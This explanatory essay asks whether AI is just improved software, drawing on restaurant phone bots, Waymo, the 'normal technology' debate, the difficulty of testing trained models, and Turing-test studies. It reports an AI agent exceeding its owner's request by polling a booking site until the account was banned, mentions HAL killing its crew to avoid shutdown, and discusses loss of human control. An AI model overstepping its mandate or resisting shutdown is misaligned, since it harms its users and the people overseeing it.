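# Is AI just better software? Human-like automated services and the risk of gradual improvement

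## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as holding a conversation or driving a car. Some people see these systems as ordinary software that has improved and will keep improving. Others think the improvement could itself become dangerous, even if it is gradual. Two everyday scenes show why the first view is appealing.

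Someone who phones a restaurant to move a table from seven o'clock to eight may hang up without knowing whether a person answered. Greene King, one of Britain's largest pub chains, has an AI voice assistant named Charlie on the phone lines of several London pubs, according to City AM's *‘Slightly unnerving’: Greene King enlists AI to answer pub phones*. Revmo AI, which sells such a system, reports 643 changed bookings at three American restaurants in *Innovative Dining Group Captures 100% of After-Hours Calls and Books 1,208 Reservations* (2026). Restaurants can also be unsure who is calling them. Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a booking call from a voice that sounded human, felt that something was off, and asked. He learned it was a bot, he told The Guardian, according to Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026).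 Even a restaurant that expects a machine may be wrong. Meta is testing a calling feature for Muse, its AI agent, and trained human staff make some of the calls, according to a 404 Media report cited in Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*.

In the other scene, a man in San Francisco gets into the back seat of a car with nobody at the wheel and rides home. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless ride-hailing company, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The service reached its fourteenth city that same month, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Unlike the caller, the passenger knows that a machine drove him, and he has no complaint about the ride.

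### One booking, five kinds of system

Much of the disagreement over whether AI is "just software" comes from people using the same word for different kinds of systems. A single request is enough to show how these systems differ: "We have a table for four on Friday at seven. Can we make it eight?"

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out, and ordinary software is a program whose behaviour programmers specify in written rules. A recorded phone menu is one example. To change a booking, the caller presses 2 and keys in a reference number. If the eight o'clock slot is free, the program records the new time, and if not, it plays an apology. Programmers anticipated each of these branches. The program cannot respond to a caller who explains that the babysitter is running late, because they wrote no rule for that.

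A trained model is also a program, but its behaviour comes from numerical settings fitted to data rather than from rules written for each case. Suppose a company has ten thousand recorded calls, and a person has marked each one as "new booking", "change" or "cancellation". A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the settings until the model's output matches the marks as often as possible. The model might then give the sentence about the babysitter a score of 0.93 for "change", even though no programmer anticipated that sentence.

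A language model is a model trained on very large amounts of text. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The surrounding software picks one fragment, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Repeating this a few dozen times can produce a reply such as "Of course, what name is the booking under?" The language model alone produces only words and doesn't change the reservation book.

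An assistant is an AI system that responds to a person's requests. It is usually a language model connected to other software that can look up information or carry out tasks. Spider's Web's *Co się dzieje, gdy AI odbiera telefon zamiast pracownika?* (2026), a rather promotional Polish article on restaurant phones, explains well how an assistant differs from a recorded menu. The menu leads callers through fixed options, while the assistant has to interpret free speech, keep track of what the caller said earlier, and stick to what the restaurant offers. To change the booking, the assistant asks for the name, checks whether eight o'clock is available, and makes the change. Google has a version for diners, which City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner* explains. A user describes the meal they want and gets a list of tables available to book.

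The step from language model to assistant introduces two terms that the rest of the debate depends on. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is what it can change in the world with the access and authority it has. Connecting a language model to a restaurant's reservation book may not change its skill with words, but it increases the model's power, because a misunderstanding can now lose someone their table.

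An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with tools. The diner now asks for dinner on Friday rather than a change to one booking, and the agent may search several sites, try different times, cancel the old table and phone the restaurant. ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* describes an Israeli venture investor who asked an agent called Instinct for a table at a sought-after Manhattan steakhouse. The agent sent about 200 requests an hour to Resy, the booking platform. At the hours when new tables came up, it checked availability every four tenths of a second, which he had not asked it to do. Resy blocked the investor's account, and he found out only when he tried to book a different dinner, with his parents.

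These kinds of system can contain one another. A phone assistant may include a trained model that turns speech into text, a language model that writes the replies, and a lot of ordinary software that records the reservations. Vendors also use the terms loosely. Revmo AI calls its product a "virtual agent", but it mostly responds to one caller's request at a time, which makes it an assistant.

### Five premises and a conclusion

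Someone who finds both the phone call and the taxi ride unremarkable may conclude that the same is true of all AI. This reasoning, which we can call "the continuity argument", has five premises when stated in full.

1. AI is a continuation of ordinary software.
2. Its services approach human ones in small steps, until people cannot tell them apart.
3. Small steps in capability bring small steps in risk.
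4. A better assistant is still a tool.
5. People can notice and correct a change that comes gradually.

Therefore AI poses no special threat.

The claim that AI poses no special threat is weaker than the claim that it does no harm. Cars can kill people and ordinary software can lose their savings, and societies deal with both through courts, inspectors, insurers and redesign. The conclusion is that AI will need more of these measures, and that nothing about it calls for a new kind of alarm.

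This argument is a reconstruction, and few writers hold all five premises. The economist Amar Bhidé comes close to the conclusion in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, where he compares AI to slowly evolving technologies and finds it more like telephony or vaccines than nuclear weapons. But his case rests on how technology in general develops, not on how software does. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep control of, but they still accept that some catastrophes are possible.

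The premises about software and small steps are the oldest. Stanford's *Defining AI*, a chapter of a study panel's 2016 report, puts calculators, thermostats, animal brains and Go-playing programs on one spectrum. The panel wrote that a calculator differs from a human brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" and not in kind. It also expected AI to keep improving incrementally, with no life-changing product appearing suddenly. Someone could accept all of this and still worry, because autonomy and generality are the features that alarm people about advanced AI, and a difference of degree in either could matter as much as a difference in kind.

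AI phone booking does seem to have improved as the panel expected. In *Restaurants Are Hiring AI to Pick Up the Phone When You Call*, Landymore relays a Wired reporter's experience of calling an earlier round of these products, when changing her mind about a reservation partway through could make the AI freeze. Revmo AI's count of 643 handled changes makes this look like steady progress, but a reporter's impression and a vendor's count are a poor way to measure it.

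"Gradually" can mean "in small steps" or "slowly", and the premise about noticing and correcting needs the change to be slow. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to company figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Spread evenly, that is growth of about 11 per cent a month. No single month would have looked like a break with the one before, yet the service grew tenfold in under two years. A city council that reviews its taxi rules every five years could have missed all of this growth. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argues that putting a technology to use is hard and takes time, so society could adjust even if AI spread much faster than earlier inventions did. That argument is about speed, so showing that the steps are small does not support it.

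The rival view is that incremental gains can change the risk by more than their size suggests, even if AI is software that improves bit by bit. One more gain may complete a set of skills that was harmless while a piece was missing, or thousands of copies may together cause trouble that a single copy did not. For example, a diner who refreshes a restaurant's booking page bothers nobody, but agents can refresh it thousands of times and take every table, and Resy has banned them, as Infostart reports. The version that worries people most concerns AI research. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes a camp that expects AI models to build better models, which build better ones again. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of a 60 per cent chance that this self-improvement arrives by 2028. *Predictions of AI doom are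 too much like Hollywood movie plots*, from Understanding AI, argues that there will be no clear moment when AI takes the work over from programmers, only generations of technology that each make the next a little easier to create. Both sides could accept that description, because a process in which each generation eases the next can speed up a great deal without a sudden jump.

### Three kinds of threat

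"Threat" covers at least three things in this debate, and a good deal of talking past one another comes from swapping them.

Everyday harm includes fraud, job loss and accidents. It affects one person or one trade at a time, and it shows up in complaints and statistics. For example, American safety agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with, according to Liberal.gr.

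A large-scale catastrophe is an event, or a quick chain of events, that kills very many people or disables something a whole society depends on, such as its power supply. People might cause one by using AI as a weapon, or an AI system might cause one through a fault or by pursuing a goal nobody intended. Bhidé has this threat in mind when he objects to comparisons with nuclear annihilation.

Lasting loss of human control means that people can no longer stop, correct or replace the systems that run their affairs. It could happen suddenly, if a very capable AI system resisted correction. It could also happen slowly, through many sensible decisions to give AI jobs that people used to do, until institutions no longer depend on people and people have lost their influence over them. Researchers call this slower route gradual disempowerment. It could happen without any deaths, and without an accident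 that someone could investigate.

Evidence about one of these threats is of little use in judging the others. Even if driverless taxis had a perfect safety record, a city might be unable to run its transport without the company that owns them. The continuity argument is most persuasive about everyday harm, where failures are frequent, visible and mostly survivable, so people can learn from them. A catastrophe may allow no second try, and losing control means losing the ability to correct mistakes. Yet the threats are routinely grouped together. Thompson lists mass job displacement, an economic bubble and an arms race in cyberweapons as fears that the "normal technology" school answers by appealing to history. History is a better guide to the first two, because economies have been through many bubbles and waves of job loss but far fewer arms races with weapons that could end them.

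### Why working systems stop counting as AI

The premise that AI is a continuation of ordinary software seems plausible partly because people tend to stop calling a technique "AI" once it works. The Stanford panel called this the "AI effect" or the "odd paradox". A new technology enters common use, people get used to it, and they apply the label to something newer. Books credit the well-known saying "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, though O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, says only that it is attributed to him.

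O'Toole's example is symbolic mathematics. Factoring polynomials and solving integrals by computer was an early goal of AI research, and researchers made so much progress that the field left AI and became a branch of algorithm design. Machine translation followed a similar path. A 2023 essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center recalls that translation was the centrepiece of AI science in the 1950s and 60s, and says people now rarely discuss it because it works. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ai died the day it was born* argues that people stop calling a system AI once they understand how it works, and demote it to "algorithm" or "statistics". The linguist Emily Bender goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, "AI is a continuation of ordinary software" is hardly a single claim,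 and we have to assess it separately for the phone menu, the language model and the agent that got its owner locked out of Resy.

People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it has proved useful and manageable, which makes continuity easy to see in hindsight. Over seventy years, this habit has produced a long list of things that once seemed like AI and turned out to be ordinary software. We can't infer from that list that the next technique will be manageable too, though it is natural to expect so, because a technique that stayed unreliable or alarming would still be called AI and would not be on the list. The same habit distorts the opposite view, since a category that keeps losing its successes will always look like a collection of unsolved problems and scandals.

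It also bears on whether people will notice gradual change. The 2023 essay's author expects AI to go on becoming ordinary "in ways that we don't question sufficiently", and worries that the less spectacular a system is, the less people will examine the biases it learned from its training data. A pub's phone assistant is news in its first year, but by its fifth, callers take it for granted.

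## Is AI a continuation of ordinary software?

The first premise of the continuity argument, that AI is a continuation of ordinary software, is obviously true on a loose reading, since even a trained model runs on instructions that programmers wrote. But a continuation can keep some features of what came before and lose others, so the premise is not very informative until we know which features carry over. Its defenders usually have in mind the history of computing and the way technologies spread through an economy, while its critics are usually thinking about how engineers build, check and repair programs.

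The fullest defence of the view that AI is a continuation of ordinary software is Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The two Princeton computer scientists mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool, predict that its economic effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did, and say people should stay in control of it, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Each of the three claims could be true without the others. Something that is a tool today may not be one in twenty years, and keeping AI under control would be just as sensible a goal for someone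 who expected it to be hard.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung reduces the effort needed to program a computer for a new task and widens the range of tasks computers can do. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* describes the rungs and quotes their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*.

The lowest rung is machines that do a single job. Early devices for tabulating census results could do only that, and a new kind of calculation called for a new device. The general-purpose computer, which arrived in the middle of the twentieth century, removed the need to build a machine for each task. The same computer can handle a restaurant's payroll and its reservations, so long as somebody writes a program for each. Machine learning then removed much of the programming. For a new task, an engineer only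 has to collect examples and choose a learning algorithm that suits them. Companies train pretrained language models once and then put them to many uses, so the user doesn't even have to collect examples. She can just type "sort these emails into complaints and bookings". Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what the next rung will be or how many remain, though in 2024 they thought that we were "not very high up".

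The ladder describes methods, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns against reading it as a history of products. New applications have become easy to build for translation and for games such as chess. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning required driving on real roads, where mistakes hurt people. The systems that choose what people see on social media also use learned models, but they can still need about a million lines of ordinary code around those models.

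All this is good evidence that the history is continuous, but the ladder's only measure is effort, which falls at every rung. A programmer who spends a week writing rules produces both a program and a text that specifies what the program will do in each case. Other engineers used to read that text when they wanted to check the program. At the machine-learning rung, an engineer collects examples instead, which saves the week of specifying behaviour but leaves no such text to read.

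Programmers had already stopped specifying some details before AI, when compilers began translating languages such as Fortran and COBOL into the binary code that programmers once wrote themselves. Understanding AI cites compilers as a sign that using computers to improve computing is nothing new. But a compiler follows fixed rules, so the Fortran text is still an exact statement of what the program does. No fixed rules connect a plain-English request to what a language model does with it, even though such requests look like the next and highest-level programming language.

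### Automation without minds

*Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls AI a "natural continuation" of efforts to automate tasks that go back at least to the industrial revolution. It argues that machines have usually done people's work by methods quite unlike people's own, so a computer that plays chess needn't have a mind any more than a pocket calculator does. The essay treats a machine running amok as a design problem. It faults the designers of HAL 9000, the fictional computer that kills its crewmates to avoid being switched off, for failing to set the computer's priorities properly.

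The same essay's remedies fit this diagnosis less well than one might expect. It proposes that autonomous machines pass certification exams before release, much as cars go through crash tests, and that they enter a "safe mode" when they leave the conditions they were meant for. These proposals are sensible, but an exam is a way to find out how something behaves when its design doesn't settle the matter. If HAL's designers had learned his priorities from an exam, it would be odd to say that they had designed them.

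The AI researcher François Chollet makes the argument about today's systems in more detail in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. By cognitive automation, he means encoding human concepts in software and using it for work that people would normally do. This includes both writing the concepts down as rules and fitting a curve to a dense sample of labelled examples. Cognitive assistance uses the same technology to extend a person's own thinking. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that sets its own goals and adapts to situations its makers didn't anticipate, which he considered science fiction for the foreseeable future. He compares AI to a cartoon, which doesn't come to life as it gets more realistic, whether animators draw every frame by hand or record an actor's movements.

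When Chollet wrote, Waymo carried the public only in Phoenix and San Francisco, and he thought driverless cars were still a very long way from working everywhere. Waymo's growth since then hardly refutes him, because the company expanded place by place, after the years of engineering he said such progress would take. Narayanan still draws on Chollet's distinction between human and machine thought in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference. He cites Chollet's view that the concepts behind human creativity combine to an extreme degree, and argues that AI has not caught up with humans in this respect.

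The agent that kept checking Resy for a steakhouse table is a harder case for Chollet. It had no goal of its own, so it wasn't autonomous in his sense. But he also says that a cartoon performs only the scenes its makers planned, and nobody had planned the constant checking. His scheme has no obvious place for a system that pursues a goal someone gave it by means nobody chose, and much of the worry about agents concerns such systems.

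### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Some critics of the premise say that a trained model isn't software. Running a model does consist of executing code, including the routine that supplies random numbers when the system picks its next word. But the useful level of description is the one that lets people predict what a system will do. An engineer can learn from a language model's code how to multiply the numbers together, but almost nothing about whether the model will be rude to a customer. Similarly, the human body is entirely chemical, but people don't use chemistry to work out why a friend has stopped calling. Every program is also a physical pattern in hardware, but someone in 1950 who insisted that programs were "just hardware" would have had little chance of predicting that programming would become a profession.

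To see where AI might differ from ordinary software, we can order tools by how much they do for us. A hammer automates almost nothing, and a lawnmower automates one fixed motion. A calculator carries out procedures that people already knew how to do on paper. A search algorithm that works through thousands of possible chess moves carries out a kind of reasoning that its programmers understand. Each tool automates something more abstract than the last, but in each case people understood the process before they built the machine. Deep learning, which trains models made of many layers of adjustable numbers, fits this series badly. It automates learning a concept from many examples, and researchers only partly understand how people or trained models do this. AlphaZero combines both kinds of automation, using an ordinary search together with a learned model that judges the positions.

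The series is suggestive, but what it suggests depends on which tools we include. People benefited from sheepdogs, yeast and aspirin without knowing how they worked. If trained models belong with these, they are still a familiar sort of thing, but they are more like medicines than calculators. Bhidé's comparison of AI with vaccines may then be more apt than the comparison with software. Regulators approve a vaccine based on trials rather than on reading its formula, and they keep counting side effects afterwards.

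### One refund rule, built twice

Suppose a restaurant group takes a £40 deposit for large tables. It refunds guests who cancel at least 24 hours ahead, but refunds for later cancellations need a manager's approval.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes a refund policy as an if-then statement: if the guest cancels at least 24 hours before the booking, refund the deposit; otherwise, send the request to the manager. To write it, she has to settle details the policy left vague, such as what happens at exactly 24 hours. She then writes unit tests, which check one part of a program against answers worked out in advance. In one test a guest cancels 25 hours ahead, in another at exactly 24 hours, and in a third a minute too late. Those tests and a look at the line itself are enough to trust the rule for every other guest, because the program applies the same comparison to all of them.

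If the programmer had skipped the tests and typed "more than 24" where she meant "24 or more", a guest who cancelled at seven on Thursday for seven on Friday would lose the deposit and complain. The programmer would enter the same times, trace the case to the faulty line, correct it, and run the tests. From then on, everyone who cancelled exactly 24 hours ahead would get a refund, and nobody else's result would change.

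The group could give the job to a language model instead. It trains the model further on 5,000 old email exchanges in which staff dealt with cancellations, and adds the policy as a standing instruction. The resulting model has a tendency to grant or refuse refunds that can vary with anything in the guest's message. If a guest writes "something's come up, can't do Friday" two days ahead, the model might give "refund" a probability of 0.99. If he writes three hours ahead, the probability might be 0.02, and if he mentions that his daughter is in hospital, 0.4. This is an improvement on the if-then statement, which can't read emails, but nobody chose the 0.4. The specification now consists of one sentence of policy and 5,000 emails, along with whatever habits the staff had when they wrote them.

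Testing also changes. Suppose the group tries the model on 1,000 sample messages and it handles every one correctly. By a statistical rule of thumb, the failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 0.3 per cent, or 300 wrong decisions in 100,000 cancellations. This limit holds only if real guests write the kind of messages that the testers did.

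A tool that does well in testing can fail when real conditions differ from the test. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a prescription is an excellent clue in old records, but it doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

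Back at the restaurant, an accountant notices after some months that late cancellers who mention a lawyer tend to get refunds. There is no line of code about lawyers to find. Perhaps staff used to give in to such threats and the model learned this from their emails, but confirming it would take a research project. The group can add an instruction to disregard legal threats, or train the model on corrected examples. Either will change this behaviour and may change others. The model might still give refunds when somebody writes "solicitor", or start refusing guests who have a legal right to one. The team therefore has to rerun all its tests and write new ones. Deep Learning with Python, a textbook, likens maintaining language models to whack-a-mole. It reports that companies patch failing prompts one by one, that small changes in wording make the patched prompts fail again, and that more than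 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers.

Many engineers would instead put the old if-then statement back, around the model. The model reads the email and drafts a reply, while ordinary code blocks the release of any deposit within 24 hours unless a manager approves it. This stops the improper refunds whatever the guest writes, but the assistant could still tell her that the money is on its way.

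### How far engineers can check a model

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety relies on that last kind of repair, on a much larger scale. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists methods from ordinary computing that they think apply equally to AI. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its job requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it passes a preset limit. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that code meets a precise specification.

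However, a proof needs a precisely stated property. An engineer could prove that the code around the refund model never releases a late deposit without a manager's approval, but it is much harder to see what formula would express "deals honestly with guests". The essay's own example is formal verification of AI-written code. Such a proof can show that the code meets its specification, but it doesn't make the model that wrote the code any easier to understand.

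Some engineers think the contrast between AI and ordinary software is overstated. Specialists can spend weeks tracing a rare bug in a large conventional system, and they never find the cause of some bugs. Engineers already treat such systems as black boxes, measure how often the parts fail, and add backups. If a car has two steering motors and each independently fails on one trip in a thousand, both will fail on the same trip only once in a million. These engineers suggest doing the same with models.

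Multiplying the failure rates works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the refund model have identical settings, so an email that misleads one will probably mislead the other, and a second copy used as a checker adds much less safety than a second motor does. A model from another company would be a better check, although companies train on much of the same text. The engineers are right that nobody fully understands a large program, and that measured failure rates are respectable evidence. But they can trace many faults in ordinary software to a line of code and correct it, and they lose most of that ability with a trained model.

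Recent measurements suggest that models have become far more accurate but not much more reliable. In his keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published in July 2026, Narayanan reported on models that three leading AI companies had released over roughly two years. Their accuracy on two sets of test tasks rose steeply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His team judges reliability by whether an agent gets the same result on repeated tries, copes with small changes in its surroundings, and can tell when it has failed, and by whether people can recover from the failure. Accuracy scores don't measure most of this. A refund agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on seven kinds of request in ten, and a restaurant could safely give it those seven. But an agent with the same score might have a three in ten chance of bungling any request, and no restaurant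 could use it unsupervised.

Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently be any two of the following, but not all three: general-purpose, automated, and usable where the stakes are high. He contrasts general-purpose agents with traditional software, which people build for one purpose. Readers might discount this finding slightly, since unreliable agents support his theory that AI will spread slowly, and he hopes that reliability will improve. Still, it is striking that a leading defender of continuity describes such a large difference in engineering.

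### Which continuity the conclusion needs

History and economics can be continuous even when the engineering changes. A mill that replaced its steam engine with electric motors still sold the same cloth, but the boilermaker could no longer repair what drove the looms. With AI, the break in engineering may partly explain why the economic history looks continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and criminal risk, and report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most still rely on decades-old statistics and a few hand-picked factors. They attribute this largely to safety, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet. If so, institutions adopt these models slowly partly because they can't check them as they would check simpler programs, and the slow adoption that makes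 AI look like ordinary software economically would also be evidence that its engineering is different.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their inferring from gradual effects that the technology is continuous, and from this that it is normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting the technology, not the technology itself. That seems right, but the reply is less convincing about code. It says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 per cent of itself, and takes this as a sign that hand-written code around models is disappearing. That may be true, but the agent mostly writes ordinary software, which people can still read and test if they make the effort.

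The claim that AI poses no special threat assumes that courts, inspectors, insurers and redesign will keep working. For that, people must be able to find out what went wrong and make a lasting repair. An inspector could do both for the if-then refund rule in an afternoon. For the learned version, she could measure how often it fails, but she would have to measure again after each repair. This is good enough for £40 deposits, and insurers have long priced human drivers on little more than accident rates. It is far less reassuring when a single failure would be a catastrophe. By the same rule of thumb as before, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million tests without a failure, under conditions like those in which the catastrophe might occur.

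The conclusion therefore needs continuity of engineering or some substitute for it, and continuity of history isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a substitute. In a 2025 guide to their views on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they separate their economic argument from their safety argument and say that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It relies on external limits on what a system may access and change, which are supposed to hold even if nobody can work out the model's behaviour from its settings.

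Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that safety has to come from outside the model. *At a glance* sums up one of their 2024 essays by comparing trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for harm. The comparison works well for misuse, where a person intends harm, but it helps less with the Resy agent, whose owner was only trying to arrange dinner.

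Their more recent statements are also conditional. Narayanan's keynote for AI as Normal Technology defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and describes resilience as the most neglected today. Believing that AI is a normal technology is consistent with believing that the defences it needs are unfinished, and AI's descent from ordinary software is a weak reason to think those defences unnecessary.

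## What it means for a service to be indistinguishable from a human one

The second premise of the continuity argument is that AI services approach human ones in small steps, until people cannot tell them apart. The phone call and the taxi ride both seem to fit, but in different ways. The passenger in San Francisco knows that nobody is driving, but he can't tell the result apart from a human driver's, because he gets home in much the same way. The caller may not know whether a person or an AI answered, and that would be true even if the restaurant had lost her reservation.

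A service is equivalent in outcome to a human one when the machine's results match a human's within a stated margin, whether or not the customer knows it is a machine. For a restaurant's phone line, the owner has to choose which results count and how large a gap is acceptable. Suppose staff correctly record 98 of every 100 changes callers request, and the owner will accept a drop of one point. An assistant that correctly records at least 97 is equivalent by that measure, but it may still fail if the owner also counts callers who hang up in irritation.

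A machine is indistinguishable in identity from a human when a stated kind of observer, under stated conditions, cannot tell the two apart better than by chance. A claim that a machine is indistinguishable needs to name the observer, because a diner who spends forty seconds on a noisy phone line might miss signs that a fraud investigator with time to study a recording could catch.

Neither definition mentions a human-like mind, meaning one that understands and wants things roughly as people do. Matching a human's results, passing as human and having a human-like mind can each occur without the other two. A driverless taxi may match a driver's results while being obviously driverless. A fraudulent call may pass as human while serving only the thief. Suppose engineers copied a human brain into a computer in every detail, gave it a tinny voice and had it answer a restaurant's phones. Its mind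 would be as human as a machine's could be, but callers would know at once that it was a machine, and if the original person was bad with dates, it would get bookings wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that researchers keep using behaviour as a stand-in for humanlike qualities, and that engineers then find ways to build systems that have the behaviour without the qualities.

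None of these properties determines how much power a system has. A restaurant assistant could have all three and control only one reservation book. A program with a robotic voice and no understanding could run a city's water supply. So even if every automated phone line and taxi matched its human counterpart, we would still have to ask what those systems were connected to in order to judge their power.

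### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass as the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

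*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) takes that wording literally, so the machine has to match whatever score the man achieves. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine has to fool them in about 30. Other researchers have used simpler pass marks. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The organisers of a commemorative event used this figure in 2014 to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing was making a forecast, not setting a pass mark. The usual mark today is 50 per cent, which is what a judge would score by guessing.

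*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiments, first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a witness, the player who answers the questions. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Games had a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

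The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules and is therefore ordinary software. The researchers tested two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts, which are written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

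Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
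| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With both groups combined, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 36 per cent of the time under the plain prompt and 73 per cent with the persona. The underlying model was the same, so a short character description made it harder to spot. GPT-4o under the plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, an ordinary program about sixty years old. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

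These choices suggest that interrogators compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, which is how Jones and Bergen interpret the results. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable clues. A machine in this game therefore has to hide some of what it can do, and the researchers delayed its replies so that it wouldn't type impossibly fast. A real service has no reason to do this. If a booking line answers at once in forty languages, callers can tell that it isn't a waiter because it is better than one. A service can therefore become easier to recognize as automated as its results improve.

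### When the machine wins too often

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73 per cent. By the definition of indistinguishability, this is a failure, because the rate is well above 50 per cent. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the human correctly in 185 games, far more often than by chance. The interrogators had noticed a real difference between the witnesses but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

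Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people differ too. If two humans competed, the one with the more engaging manner might win most of the games, so a machine that beats most people may simply be at the convincing end of the human range. That is a good reason to call the machine humanlike, but it isn't indistinguishable, because one could still identify it by reversing the verdict.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, conclude that if judges are right less than half the time, the researchers ran the experiment incorrectly. That seems too harsh, because judges in a well-run experiment could still share a mistaken idea of how machines write. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found such a mistake among Finns. They ran a three-party test in Finnish and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, partly because companies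 have less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from formal Finnish. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial language as the sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. A judge who attributed the more colloquial answer to the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases.

Yet over all 178 exchanges the judges were right 66 times and wrong 70 times, which looks like guessing. They did somewhat better than chance with questions about memories and tastes and questions that probed known weaknesses of language models, and this offset the mistake about slang. An overall score near 50 per cent can therefore hide the fact that people are misreading a strong clue.

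Reversing the verdict helps only someone who already knows which way people tend to err. A phone company with a million labelled calls could find this out, but a diner making one call can't. Reversing the verdict might not work for long either, since anyone can rewrite a persona prompt to use less slang.

### Fifty right answers out of a hundred

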